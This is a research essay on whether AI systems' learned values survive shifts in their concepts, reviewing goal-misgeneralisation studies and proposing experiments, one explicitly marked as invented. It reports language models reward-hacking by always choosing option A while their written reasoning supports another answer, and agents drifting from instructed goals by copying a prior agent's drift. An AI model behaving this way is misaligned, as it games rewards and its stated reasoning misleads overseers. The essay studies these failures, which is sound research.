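CoinRun doesn't show that a value broke under an ontology shift. Let R be a reward for reaching the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. On Armstrong and colleagues' definition, an agent misgeneralises if it acts as if it is pursuing R′ everywhere, but as if it is pursuing R only in training. Both rewards stay well defined when the coin moves, and the agent's actual goal was quite robust, since the agent pursued it through a wall. In an ontology shift, the concepts that define R′ change, and the dispute is about what happens to R′ then.

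*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) traces such failures to training environments that fit two or more substantially different goals. Training in them may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This ambiguity exists before anyone changes the agent's concepts, so an experimenter who trained an agent on CoinRun, changed its ontology and then saw it ignore the coin might blame the ontology shift for a goal the agent had all along.

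Experiments need to establish what the learned value tracks before the shift. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on both the true goal and the suspected correlate, in levels where the two differ. A low score on the true goal with a high score on the correlate suggests that the agent is pursuing a different goal, while low scores on both suggest incompetence.

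Training can also determine what a learned value refers to. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, and agents kept using location as a guide until the top-right region where cheese appeared in training was quite large. Agents trained with enough variety would be better subjects for ontology shift experiments, because the experimenter would know what they valued at the start.

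Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and an algorithm called ACE produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis, and the agent trained on the chosen hypothesis collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without a person's choice, collected 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check these results. They suggest that an agent can hedge between two possible referents, but only if it can represent both, and an ontology shift may remove one of them.

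### Objects no agent had seen

A new environment is closer to an ontology shift when it contains unfamiliar kinds of things. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. Finally, they presented each agent with pairs drawn from 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had encountered before.

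The agents' choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of its choices in the remaining pairs. The values an agent learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued that feature more and the new goal's other feature less, so reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final values.

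The robust-values camp can point to the orderly choices and the persistence of early values. The fragile-values camp can reply that orderly extensions of a value need not be the intended ones. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that case. Apparently the network and the task both affect which feature a value extends to. This fits Ngo's claim that the problem is values with several reasonable translations. However, seeing a green object for the first time needn't change how an agent represents objects in general, so neither camp has to concede.

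### Language models that learned to choose A

Language models can misgeneralise in much the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on versions where the correct answer was always option A, and trained control copies on the same questions with the options shuffled. They rewarded correct answers, but the models trained without shuffling could earn every reward by always choosing A.

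On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the control copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% and chose A a third of the time. The copies trained on option A scored about 26%, little better than guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. Some larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy after the same training.

The models had to write out their reasoning before they answered. On 66% of the questions, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong answer after writing reasoning that a second language model judged to support the right one. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, put the rate at only 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but the control copies had far lower rates on both checks, at 6% and 0% respectively. Part of the network evidently still computed the right answer, but the final choice didn't depend on it. The natural-abstraction view allows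 for the same gap between what a network computes and what it chooses after an ontology shift.

The tendency to choose option A carried over from mathematics to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies trained on option A chose it 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for the controls. Mishra and colleagues also tested one moral question with a harmful option and an honest one. The trained model chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts when it was option A and never when it was option B. An experimenter who tested only the first arrangement might have concluded that training on mathematics had made the model favor harmful answers.

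Further training on shuffled questions repaired some models but not others. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mismatch between reasoning and choice fell below 1%, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Supporters of co-adaptation can cite the fact that the repair worked best where training exercised the right behaviour, while supporters of the fragile-values view can cite the differences between models and seeds. But the models had a concept of a correct answer throughout, so this was another case in which training failed to establish what the learned value referred to.

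### Goals that come from the prompt

Other experiments give language-model agents a goal in their instructions and then run them on longer tasks. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, tested agents in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All of them strayed from their instructions to some degree, especially under adversarial pressure. One likely reason is that agents increasingly imitate earlier patterns as the context grows.

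More recent agents drift less from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. The agents held to the goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But if the context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

The goal of making money for a hedge fund came from an instruction, whereas the model's tendency to follow instructions was learned. A long record of another agent ignoring its instructions may weaken that tendency. All the views can accept this, because the agents didn't need new concepts. But it complicates experiments that introduce an ontology through a long transcript. If an earlier agent in the transcript describes water as flow and lets the lakes run dry, the river-basin system may copy the neglect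 without adopting the concepts.

### What talking and reading change

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a long context affects a model's opinions. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, and asked again with the record of the task still in its context. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour by having models choose actions that implied a position, such as which tool to use.

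The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | — | — | 27.2 | 23.3 |
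| Gemini 2.5 Pro | — | — | 13.0 | 25.6 |

GPT-5's stated beliefs changed by as much as 72.7% when another model used a chosen persuasion technique on it. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. The two measures can differ considerably for the same model, so an experimenter who records only one may miss part of a shift.

The debate figures probably overstate how easily firm values change. The researchers chose risky requests that one model in the pair had accepted and the other had refused, so many were presumably borderline.

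GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs after reading conservative or progressive texts, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 points after the conservative texts and fell by only 1.4 points after the progressive ones. If half the texts were of each kind, about a third of the changed answers moved away from the text's political position. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between answers. Testing the model with a neutral text of the same length would help measure that variation.

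Geng and colleagues also tested which part of a text changed a model's position. In a smaller set of texts and topics, they blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, the same as with the full texts. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90% of cases after reading only 50 relevant sentences, so either the framing or the specific information seems to have been enough for this model.

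The fragile-values camp can say that ordinary reading and conversation redirected the models' moral and political choices, while the robust-values camp can say that the models encountered new arguments and changed their beliefs. The models may also have been imitating the text. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to measure what outcomes a model expected from each option before and after the reading or conversation. They also didn't test how long the changes last. Clearing the context should bring back the old answers, because the weights are the same, but later conversation might restore them only partly.

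Putting a new ontology in the context is a fair test only if the model treats it as knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows that ordinary prompting falls well short of this. When researchers put a false claim in the prompt, an unmodified Qwen3-8B often went along with it but nearly always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the claim as if the model already knew it. After the researchers finetuned the model with documents about 10,000 other claims, the figure was 86%. They also estimated which words the model's intermediate activations corresponded to, and words such as "false" appeared far less often in the finetuned model than in the unmodified one.

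The finetuned model did worse on events that took place after its original training. It had no information about them, so it tended to treat the prompt as true. A model might have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar ontology. The researchers didn't measure values, so their results are consistent with every view.

### The worldviews of eight models

The contexts in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) come closer to changing what a model says exists. The researchers gave two surveys to eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One survey, which 5,171 people had already taken, covers whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive. The other has 42 questions on topics such as human nature, truth, morality and whether nature is conscious.

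Without any special prompt, the models as a group rated the world lower than people did on all four scales of the first survey, with the largest gap on whether it is alive. On the second survey, they agreed on about half the positions.

The researchers then changed the context. A one-sentence prompt such as "You are a philosopher" had no effect on the first survey and moved only a few positions on the second. The 171-word contemplative prompt, which presented four principles including mindfulness and boundless care, had more effect, as did the dialogues, in which two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages with no set task. The researchers also gave the models 300 harmful scientific requests, along with 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, to find out whether the models had just become more likely to refuse everything.

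| Context | World survey | Broader worldview | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a tax accountant" | Small changes | Moderate changes | Moderate rise | Some rise |
| A tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes | Small changes | Largest changes of any identity | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |
| Contemplative prompt | World rated safer and more alive | More than half of positions moved | Sharp rise | Small rise |
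| Dialogue with a copy | Higher on all four scales | More positions moved than with an identity prompt | Rise in every model that had room for one | No rise in Gemini or DeepSeek, about sixfold in Grok |

After the dialogues, models were less likely to favour mechanistic explanations and more likely to say that nature is conscious and that morality is relative. These are partly claims about what exists, so changing them is closer to an ontology shift than changing an opinion on gun control would be. But the training data surely included both mechanistic and spiritual views, and the dialogues may only have changed which vocabulary the models used.

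It is also unclear whether the new worldview caused the safer answers. Across prompts and models, a shift towards moral relativism correlated with a rise in safe answers (0.66), but also with refusing harmless requests (0.53), so some of the link may reflect a general readiness to refuse. Dialogues that ended in spiritual language were followed by larger safety gains, but they came mostly from different models than the other dialogues. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, even a dialogue about arithmetic made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

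The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which differ in their weights, not just their context. The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive. The version Meta trained further as an assistant scored significantly lower on all three. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harmful requests may come to see the world as more dangerous, which would fit the co-adaptation view. But the pretrained version may have imitated a person filling in a survey, while the assistant answered as an AI. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

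The surveys measure what a model says about the world and the safety tests measure what it refuses, but neither measures what its values are about. If a model that objects to suffering came to say that rivers are conscious, it might start to protect rivers, go on protecting only people and animals, or change only its tone. The robust-values camp can cite safety that held up as worldviews changed, and the fragile-values camp can cite moral positions that moved after some aimless conversation. Neither camp had a reason to predict the opposite of either result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

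### Controlled worlds that lack a value measure

Researchers have built worlds in which they control exactly what is new, though for other purposes. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two matching sets of 6,290 documents made from the same network of facts. One set uses real names, and the other replaces them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The kinds of thing and the relations between them stay the same. Models answered questions and navigated between pages better with the real names, and giving them the documents to read reduced this advantage but didn't remove it.

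SynthWorlds is useful as a control because it renames everything without shifting the ontology. An experimenter could have a model divide a grant between organisations in each world. If the model favoured a real hospital over a real casino but had no preference between their renamed counterparts, its choice would depend on something it associated with the names. Both camps should expect a preference for hospitals in general to survive the renaming. If the experimenter then changed the categories too, any further loss of the preference would be better evidence about ontology. Because models reason less well in the renamed world, the experimenter would also need to check that the model had understood which organisation was the hospital.

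Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, go further and change the rules. Their system plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write notes about which objects exist and how they behave, then turns these notes into a program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction fails, it revises the program. This raised Claude's score, which measures how efficiently it plays compared with people, from 1.5% to 78.4%.

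Courtis and colleagues tested three kinds of change in one game: new behaviour for an existing object, new objects and relations, and a change to a rule that applies everywhere. New behaviour for an existing object is mostly a new belief stated in old concepts, while adding new objects and relations is an ontology shift by definition. Their usual way of organising the program saved the most rewriting when a single object's behaviour changed. New objects usually required extensive revision, however the program was organised. Some of the repairs that took the most work came after a version of the system had sorted objects into the wrong types too early.

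OPINE-World writes down its ontology, which makes it unusually easy for an experimenter to check that an induced shift has occurred. It also writes down its goal as a condition on objects. In one game, every answer square must have the colour determined by neighbouring squares. If a revision removes the category of answer squares, this condition loses its inputs, as de Blanc's utility function did. OPINE-World can then work out a new goal from further rewards, which hides the problem. Withholding rewards after the revision would force it to apply the old goal to the new categories, and repeated runs could show whether it always chose the same objects. This would test how Claude translates a goal that the system has written down. To test a value in Claude's own weights, the experimenter would first need to find one that influences how Claude plays.

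## Designs in which the predictions diverge

Five designs would separate the views' predictions more sharply than the published experiments did. Each is a proposal derived from the views' arguments, though researchers have run experiments similar to some of them. All five assume that the experimenter has fitted the value beforehand, has a manipulation check and has registered each view's predictions.

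### Splitting a valued concept in two

*Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis) uses mass as an example of a concept that split. Relativity replaced it with rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Suppose engineers who knew only classical physics trained a system to gather as much mass as possible. At the speed of an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing in training could show which one the system valued. At 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is twice rest mass, so a system that values relativistic mass can double its score by accelerating the matter it already has to that speed, while a system that values rest mass has to find more matter.

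Stuart Armstrong, whose team tried to repair the CoinRun agent, calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering". His remedy is concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some old concepts have one real successor and others have several. Temperature has at least two, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy in physics and the feeling of hot or cold in neuroscience. He thinks inertial mass had only one real successor, whereas Votsis counts two. Because people can disagree about the successors, experimenters should list the candidates before they see any choices.

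The list also depends on what the system encounters next. Armstrong describes images of two identical digits, one above the other, with the label "zero" or "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also predict the label. If later images put a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits predict different labels. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different set of features gives conflicting predictions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that new facts always allow perverse candidates, such as wanting a large bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's earlier behaviour pointed to it.

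A system might also hedge between candidate successors. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to add their logarithms. If one successor gets x of ten units of food and a second gets the rest, log x + log(10 − x) is highest at x = 5. A system that hedges this way therefore divides the food equally, while a system that values only one of the successors gives it all the food.

The experiment has four steps.

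1. Train the value on data in which the two successors always occur together.
2. Measure which features of the old concept the value depends on.
3. Finetune the model on documents that describe the successors as separate things.
4. Offer choices in which helping one successor harms the other.

One control group reads equally long documents that add facts about the old concept without splitting it. Another reads documents that split a concept the model doesn't value, to test whether the documents themselves make one kind of successor concept more attractive.

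| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values camp | Copies from different seeds favour different successors, and the documents' wording affects the choice | Nearly all copies favour the same successor, whatever the wording |
| Mechanism-based view | Each copy favours the successor that more strongly activates the representations its value circuit reads | Those activations don't predict the choice |
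| Co-adaptation view | The value goes to the successor that mattered in more of the situations where it guided choices, or to both | The value goes to a successor that made no difference in those situations |
| Natural-abstraction view | The value goes to the successor that several separate observations reveal, if it stays attached to a concept at all | The value usually goes to a successor that only one kind of observation reveals |

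The closest published experiment separates two features of an object instead of splitting a concept. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents, differing only in their random seeds, in a simpler version of the maze where Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as the original agent had. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

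The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Some agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line through the green channel, so what looked like a preference for its shape was a response to green. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

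Supporters of the fragile-values view can cite the disagreement between seeds, which did not appear in CoinRun. Supporters of the mechanism-based view can reply that the disagreement was partly predictable from what each agent had learned to detect. This result is consistent with CoinRun's if seeds diverge mainly when several features are about equally easy to learn. But the agents only encountered new objects, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when their concepts change.

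### One animal that turns out to be two

The following example and its results are invented. A small language model manages a pond of orlets, animals with a hard shell and a blue glow. An experimenter trains 80 copies from different seeds to choose whatever keeps more orlets alive. Before the shift, each copy must choose between saving an orlet with a cracked shell and saving one whose glow has faded.

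Half of the copies then read documents in which biologists discover that an orlet is two organisms living together, as a lichen is a fungus and an alga. One, the casker, builds the shell, and the other, the glimmer, lives inside it and gives off the light. Either can survive alone, and the pond often has room for only one of them. Caskers leave shells, tracks and eggs, but glimmers can be detected only by their glow. The other 40 copies read equally long documents about what orlets eat. All the shifted copies pass a manipulation check on what will happen to the light after a casker dies.

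In the control group, 38 of the 40 copies still protect orlets. The shifted copies behave as follows.

| Choice after the shift | Copies |
|---|---|
| Protects caskers | 22 |
| Protects glimmers | 8 |
| Divides resources between them | 6 |
| Protects neither | 4 |

Two shifted copies picked at random fall into different groups 64% of the time, compared with 10% for the controls. This matches the fragile-values camp's prediction that seeds would diverge. The camp also predicted that wording would matter, which the experimenter tested with two sets of documents. Of the 20 copies that read about caskers first, 12 protect caskers, compared with 10 of the 20 that read about glimmers first. This difference of two copies gives the prediction about wording little support.

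A supporter of co-adaptation would stress that 36 of the 40 copies still protect at least one of the organisms. Ruthenis would expect the test with the damaged orlets to predict which organism each copy protects. The test is right for 24 of the 30 copies that chose a single successor, only two more than the 22 that always guessing "casker" would get right. A method that is right 73% of the time would get 24 or more in about 27% of such experiments.

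The experimenter also measured whether the word "casker" or "glimmer" more strongly activated the representation that each copy's value circuit had read before the shift. This measurement predicts 27 of the 30 choices. A method that is right 73% of the time would do this well in only about 2% of experiments. This is the best result for any view, but the comparison unfairly favors the mechanism-based view because this measurement came after the shift, while the test with damaged orlets came before it.

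The natural-abstraction view predicted that caskers would inherit the value, because more kinds of observation reveal them. They did in 22 of 30 cases, but this may be because the shell was the more prominent feature in training. To test this, the experimenter would have to repeat the experiment with glimmers that leave several traces and caskers that leave only one.

The eight copies that protect glimmers aren't necessarily wrong, because nobody decided during training which organism the model should care about. The experiment therefore measures how predictably a value transfers, rather than how often it transfers to the correct organism.

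### Reaching the same concepts slowly or at once

Comparing gradual with abrupt change requires intermediate stages between the old task and the new one. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, create them by taking a share α of examples from the new task and 1 − α from the old one, then raising α in small steps. Where the inputs stay the same and only the labels change, they blend the labels instead.

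Liu and Mou tested whether gradual change preserves a network's ability to learn. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 rounds. When they changed in steps of 0.02, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Liu and Mou also proved that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss function, training can follow a moving optimum any distance, provided each step is small enough and training converges before the next one. Co-adaptation theorists reason about values in much the same way, but this experiment didn't test whether the network retained anything it had learned earlier.

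For the orlets, the experimenter could raise α from 0.1 to 0.9 in nine equal steps. If each step uses M documents, a copy reads 4.5M documents that treat orlets as one animal and 4.5M that treat them as two. The abrupt group reads the same documents, but all the old ones come first. Both groups then read a batch about caskers and glimmers, so they differ only in the order of the documents.

Gradual change could help for the general reasons that Liu and Mou describe, so this design alone doesn't test co-adaptation. To test it, half of each group should practise protecting orlets throughout, while the other half spends the same time on unrelated tasks.

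| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values camp | Copies diverge on both routes | Copies agree as closely as before the shift on both routes |
| Mechanism-based view | A value survives if its circuit still receives the signal, and the route makes no further difference | Copies whose circuits receive equal signals still differ by route |
| Co-adaptation view | Gradual change helps, but only with practice along the way | Gradual change doesn't help, or helps just as much without practice |
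| Natural-abstraction view | Redundant concepts end up equivalent on both routes, though values may not stay attached to them | The abrupt route destroys a redundant concept that the gradual route preserves |

Both groups need several tests over time. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a "stability gap", a temporary drop in performance on old tasks just after an abrupt switch. An experimenter who tests the abrupt group only at that point could mistake the temporary drop for a lost value.

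Gradual change can also increase forgetting, as it did in *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark for networks that learn from graphs, even though smoother transitions helped nearly every method adapt. As the overlap between successive tasks rose from 4% to 92%, forgetting under one method worsened from 37.6% to 48.0%. The benchmark measures skills, not values, but its results are a reason not to assume that gradual change is safe.

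### A natural group and an arbitrary one

The natural-abstraction view's predictions differ most from the others' when a model values two things equally but only one is a natural concept. The experimenter invents two groups of animals. Members of one group share a diet, a call, a body plan and a habitat, so several separate observations reveal membership. Members of the other have nothing in common except being on the same royal list. After training the model to protect both groups equally, the experimenter introduces a new classification that cuts across both.

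An experiment that tested concepts but not values shows that training text can teach a model a chosen grouping of entities. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about the properties into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to seven billion weights. They also taught the models a new property of one entity without mentioning its closest relative. The models gave the relative a higher probability of having that property than of having properties they had learned about more distant entities. This difference disappeared in a control without shared properties, so it came from the shared properties and not from the training procedure.

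The researchers then taught some models a second tree that used the same names but grouped them differently. The old grouping gradually faded, but these models learned the new one less well than copies from the same checkpoint that were never taught the first tree. Because old concepts can weaken the learning of new ones, an experimenter who sees the value for the natural group survive should check that the model fully learned the new classification of that group.

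Making the two attachments equal will probably be hard. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) shows one way to build training data for a single value. For each pair of responses, a language model estimates how likely a judge with that value is to prefer the first, prefer the second or have no preference. Discarding the pairs where the judge would probably have no preference leaves those where the value bears on the choice. The experimenter could train the model under study on such pairs until it gives up the same number of other animals to save a member of either group.

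The arbitrary group may need more examples to reach the same strength of attachment, and the extra training could itself make a value more durable. A second comparison should therefore match the number of examples instead. If the natural group does better in both comparisons, neither the number of examples nor the strength of attachment can explain the result alone.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
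|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values camp | Both values scatter wherever the new classification offers several reasonable counterparts | Copies agree on one counterpart for each group, even though several are reasonable |
| Mechanism-based view | Protection of the arbitrary group fails member by member, while protection of the natural group survives or fails as a whole, if that is how the circuits read them | The circuits' inputs don't predict which animals lose protection |
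| Co-adaptation view | Both values survive about equally, given equal strength and practice | The natural group does much better despite equal strength and practice |
| Natural-abstraction view | The value for the natural group survives more often | The value for the arbitrary group survives just as often |

Model size complicates this design because a very small or very large model may treat the natural group as another list. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that models with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights recalled every example perfectly but relied on matching sentence templates instead of learning the category's structure. Sobotka and colleagues found that grouping became weaker as model size increased and the amount of data stayed fixed, and suggest that larger models memorise the individual facts faster.

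### Edits of equal size on and off the path

Here the experimenter uses half of the available situations to look for the causal path from the concept of an orlet to the choice to protect it. One method is to replace activations, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. The experimenter then edits the path in some copies of the model and edits other parts in the rest, and tests all the copies in the remaining situations.

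The edits on and off the path should disturb the model equally in some respect other than the value being tested, such as its predictions about the weather. Matching the edits' size isn't enough. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√512, or 0.04, with the direction a circuit reads. A random edit would therefore do little to the value even if the experimenter had the wrong account of how the value works. The experimenter also shouldn't optimise either edit to change the choice, because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to randomly chosen parts of a network could control truthfulness.

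On the mechanism-based view, only the edit on the path should change how the model treats orlets. Equal harm from both edits would be a serious problem for that view if the path had already predicted the model's choices in new situations. The same result would fit the view that networks spread their values too thinly for a path to exist.

The other views differ about what further training will restore, so the experimenter should leave the edit in place and divide the copies again. One half trains only on predicting text about the pond, and the other half practises protecting orlets. Co-adaptation theorists expect practice to restore a weakened value, and would have to explain why it failed to recover in copies where it still had some influence. Natural-abstraction theorists expect prediction alone to restore the concept. It would count against them if the copies predicted text about the pond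 as well as they did before the edit but still had no usable representation of an orlet.

If values are fragile, copies given the same edit on the path should come to value different correlates, some shells and others the blue glow. If every copy instead became less protective by a similar amount and then recovered the same referent, proponents of the fragile-values view would have to explain why the edit never redirected the value.

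### More time to think

Soares's argument about reflection concerns how an agent handles its conflicts, so one experiment should vary how much an agent can reflect. After the split, each copy chooses between caskers and glimmers immediately, after 500 words of reasoning about what an orlet really was, or after 5,000 words of it. A control group writes equally long passages about the chemistry of the pond.

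Longer reasoning introduces more randomness, so copies may disagree more even if their values are identical. To correct for this, the experimenter can run each copy twice and subtract its disagreement with itself from the disagreement between copies. If two copies disagree on 30% of choices and each copy disagrees with itself on 18%, the excess is 12 percentage points.

Soares should expect the excess to grow with more reasoning about orlets, and a steady fall in the excess across many values would count against his prediction. Ruthenis should expect reasoning to bring each copy closer to what its earlier choices implied. If longer reasoning made those choices worse predictors of the final choice, he would have to explain what was guiding the final choice.

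Supporters of the natural-abstraction view should expect copies to move towards the same description of the organisms, whether or not they agree about which to protect. Persistent disagreement between copies about a well-supported distinction would count against this view. Co-adaptation theorists should expect reasoning to help most in copies that have practised applying the value in several vocabularies. Their theory would lose support if that practice made no difference.

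On the mechanism-based view, reasoning affects choices by activating representations. An experimenter can test this by giving one copy the reasoning that another copy wrote. If the text activates the same representations in both copies but their choices don't become more alike, proponents of the view need another explanation for the effect of reasoning.

The content of the reasoning can show where copies diverge. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored information about users affects reasoning, sorts each step into four broad kinds of value, such as preventing harm or completing a task, and 11 narrower ones. Different models agreed on the labels over 83% of the time. An experimenter could use similar labels to check whether copies begin with the same concerns and diverge later, as Soares's account suggests.

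This design needs larger models than the others. Sobotka and colleagues found that their model with 160 million weights couldn't apply a property given in its prompt to a later mention of the same entity, so they used models with about a billion weights. In those models, a few examples in the prompt overrode the grouping learned in training. Reasoning that returns to the old description of orlets might likewise undo the shift for the rest of the conversation.

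### Eight conditions in one experiment

A single experiment with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions can compare gradual with abrupt change, natural with arbitrary groups, and edits on the path with edits off it. Every copy receives its edit just before the shift and practises the value throughout. In their simplest forms, three of the views make the following predictions.

| Change | Valued group | Edit | Co-adaptation | Natural abstraction | Mechanism-based |
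|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Natural | Off path | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Gradual | Natural | On path | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Gradual | Arbitrary | Off path | Survives | No guarantee | Survives |
| Gradual | Arbitrary | On path | Survives | No guarantee | Fails |
| Abrupt | Natural | Off path | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Abrupt | Natural | On path | Fails | Survives | Fails |
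| Abrupt | Arbitrary | Off path | Fails | No guarantee | Survives |
| Abrupt | Arbitrary | On path | Fails | No guarantee | Fails |

Each view predicts that a different column matters. An experiment with only the top row couldn't distinguish them, however many copies it used. The fragile-values camp should expect values throughout the table to change or fail more often than in unshifted copies, and copies in the same condition to disagree about what to protect. The views can also be right at the same time. For example, gradual change might help only when the edit is off the path, because an edit on the path leaves no signal for training to reinforce.

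The number of copies matters more than the number of questions each one answers, because the independent unit is the trained model. Suppose that 65% of copies retain the value whether the change is gradual or abrupt. If an experimenter trains one copy under each condition, there is a 46% chance that one retains the value and the other loses it. A thousand prompts would measure each copy precisely enough to establish that the two differ, but they wouldn't show whether the pace of change caused the difference.

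*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) follows this principle. It estimates uncertainty by resampling both the trained adapters (small sets of added weights) and the test questions. Even separate copies may not be fully independent. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that models with shared training data aren't independent draws, and copies finetuned from one base model share far more than training data. Results from such copies apply only to that base model until someone repeats the experiment with others.

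Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of copies that retain the value in two groups, and let p̄ be their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

copies. To distinguish 80% retention from 50%, this gives 38.5, or 39 copies per group. Because every copy takes part in all three comparisons, ten copies in each of the eight conditions are enough, for a total of 80. If the experimenter lowers the significance level to allow for three tests, each group needs about 52.

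To detect a combined effect, in which gradual change helps natural groups 30 points more than it helps arbitrary ones, the experimenter needs roughly four times as many copies, or about 39 in every condition and 312 altogether. Needing this many runs makes small models attractive. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, training took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours. At those speeds, 312 runs would take about nine days in the simplified maze and 17 months in the original.

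Even 39 copies may miss rare outcomes. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one copy in 512 behaves this way, a group of 39 has only a 7% chance of including such a copy.

### How the designs go wrong

| Design | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a concept | The documents make one successor more appealing | The choice reverses when the experimenter swaps the successors' roles in the documents |
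| Splitting a concept | An agent helps one successor by accident on its way to the other | It also runs into invisible objects, as agents in the simplified maze did about 20% of the time |
| Gradual or abrupt change | The gradual group hasn't finished changing its concepts | It fails the manipulation check more often |
| Natural or arbitrary group | The model memorises the natural group as a list | It doesn't protect a new animal that has all the group's properties |
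| Edits on and off the path | The experimenter has found the wrong path | Replacing activations there doesn't change choices in new situations |
| Edits on and off the path | The edit causes general damage | Performance falls on tasks that have nothing to do with the value |
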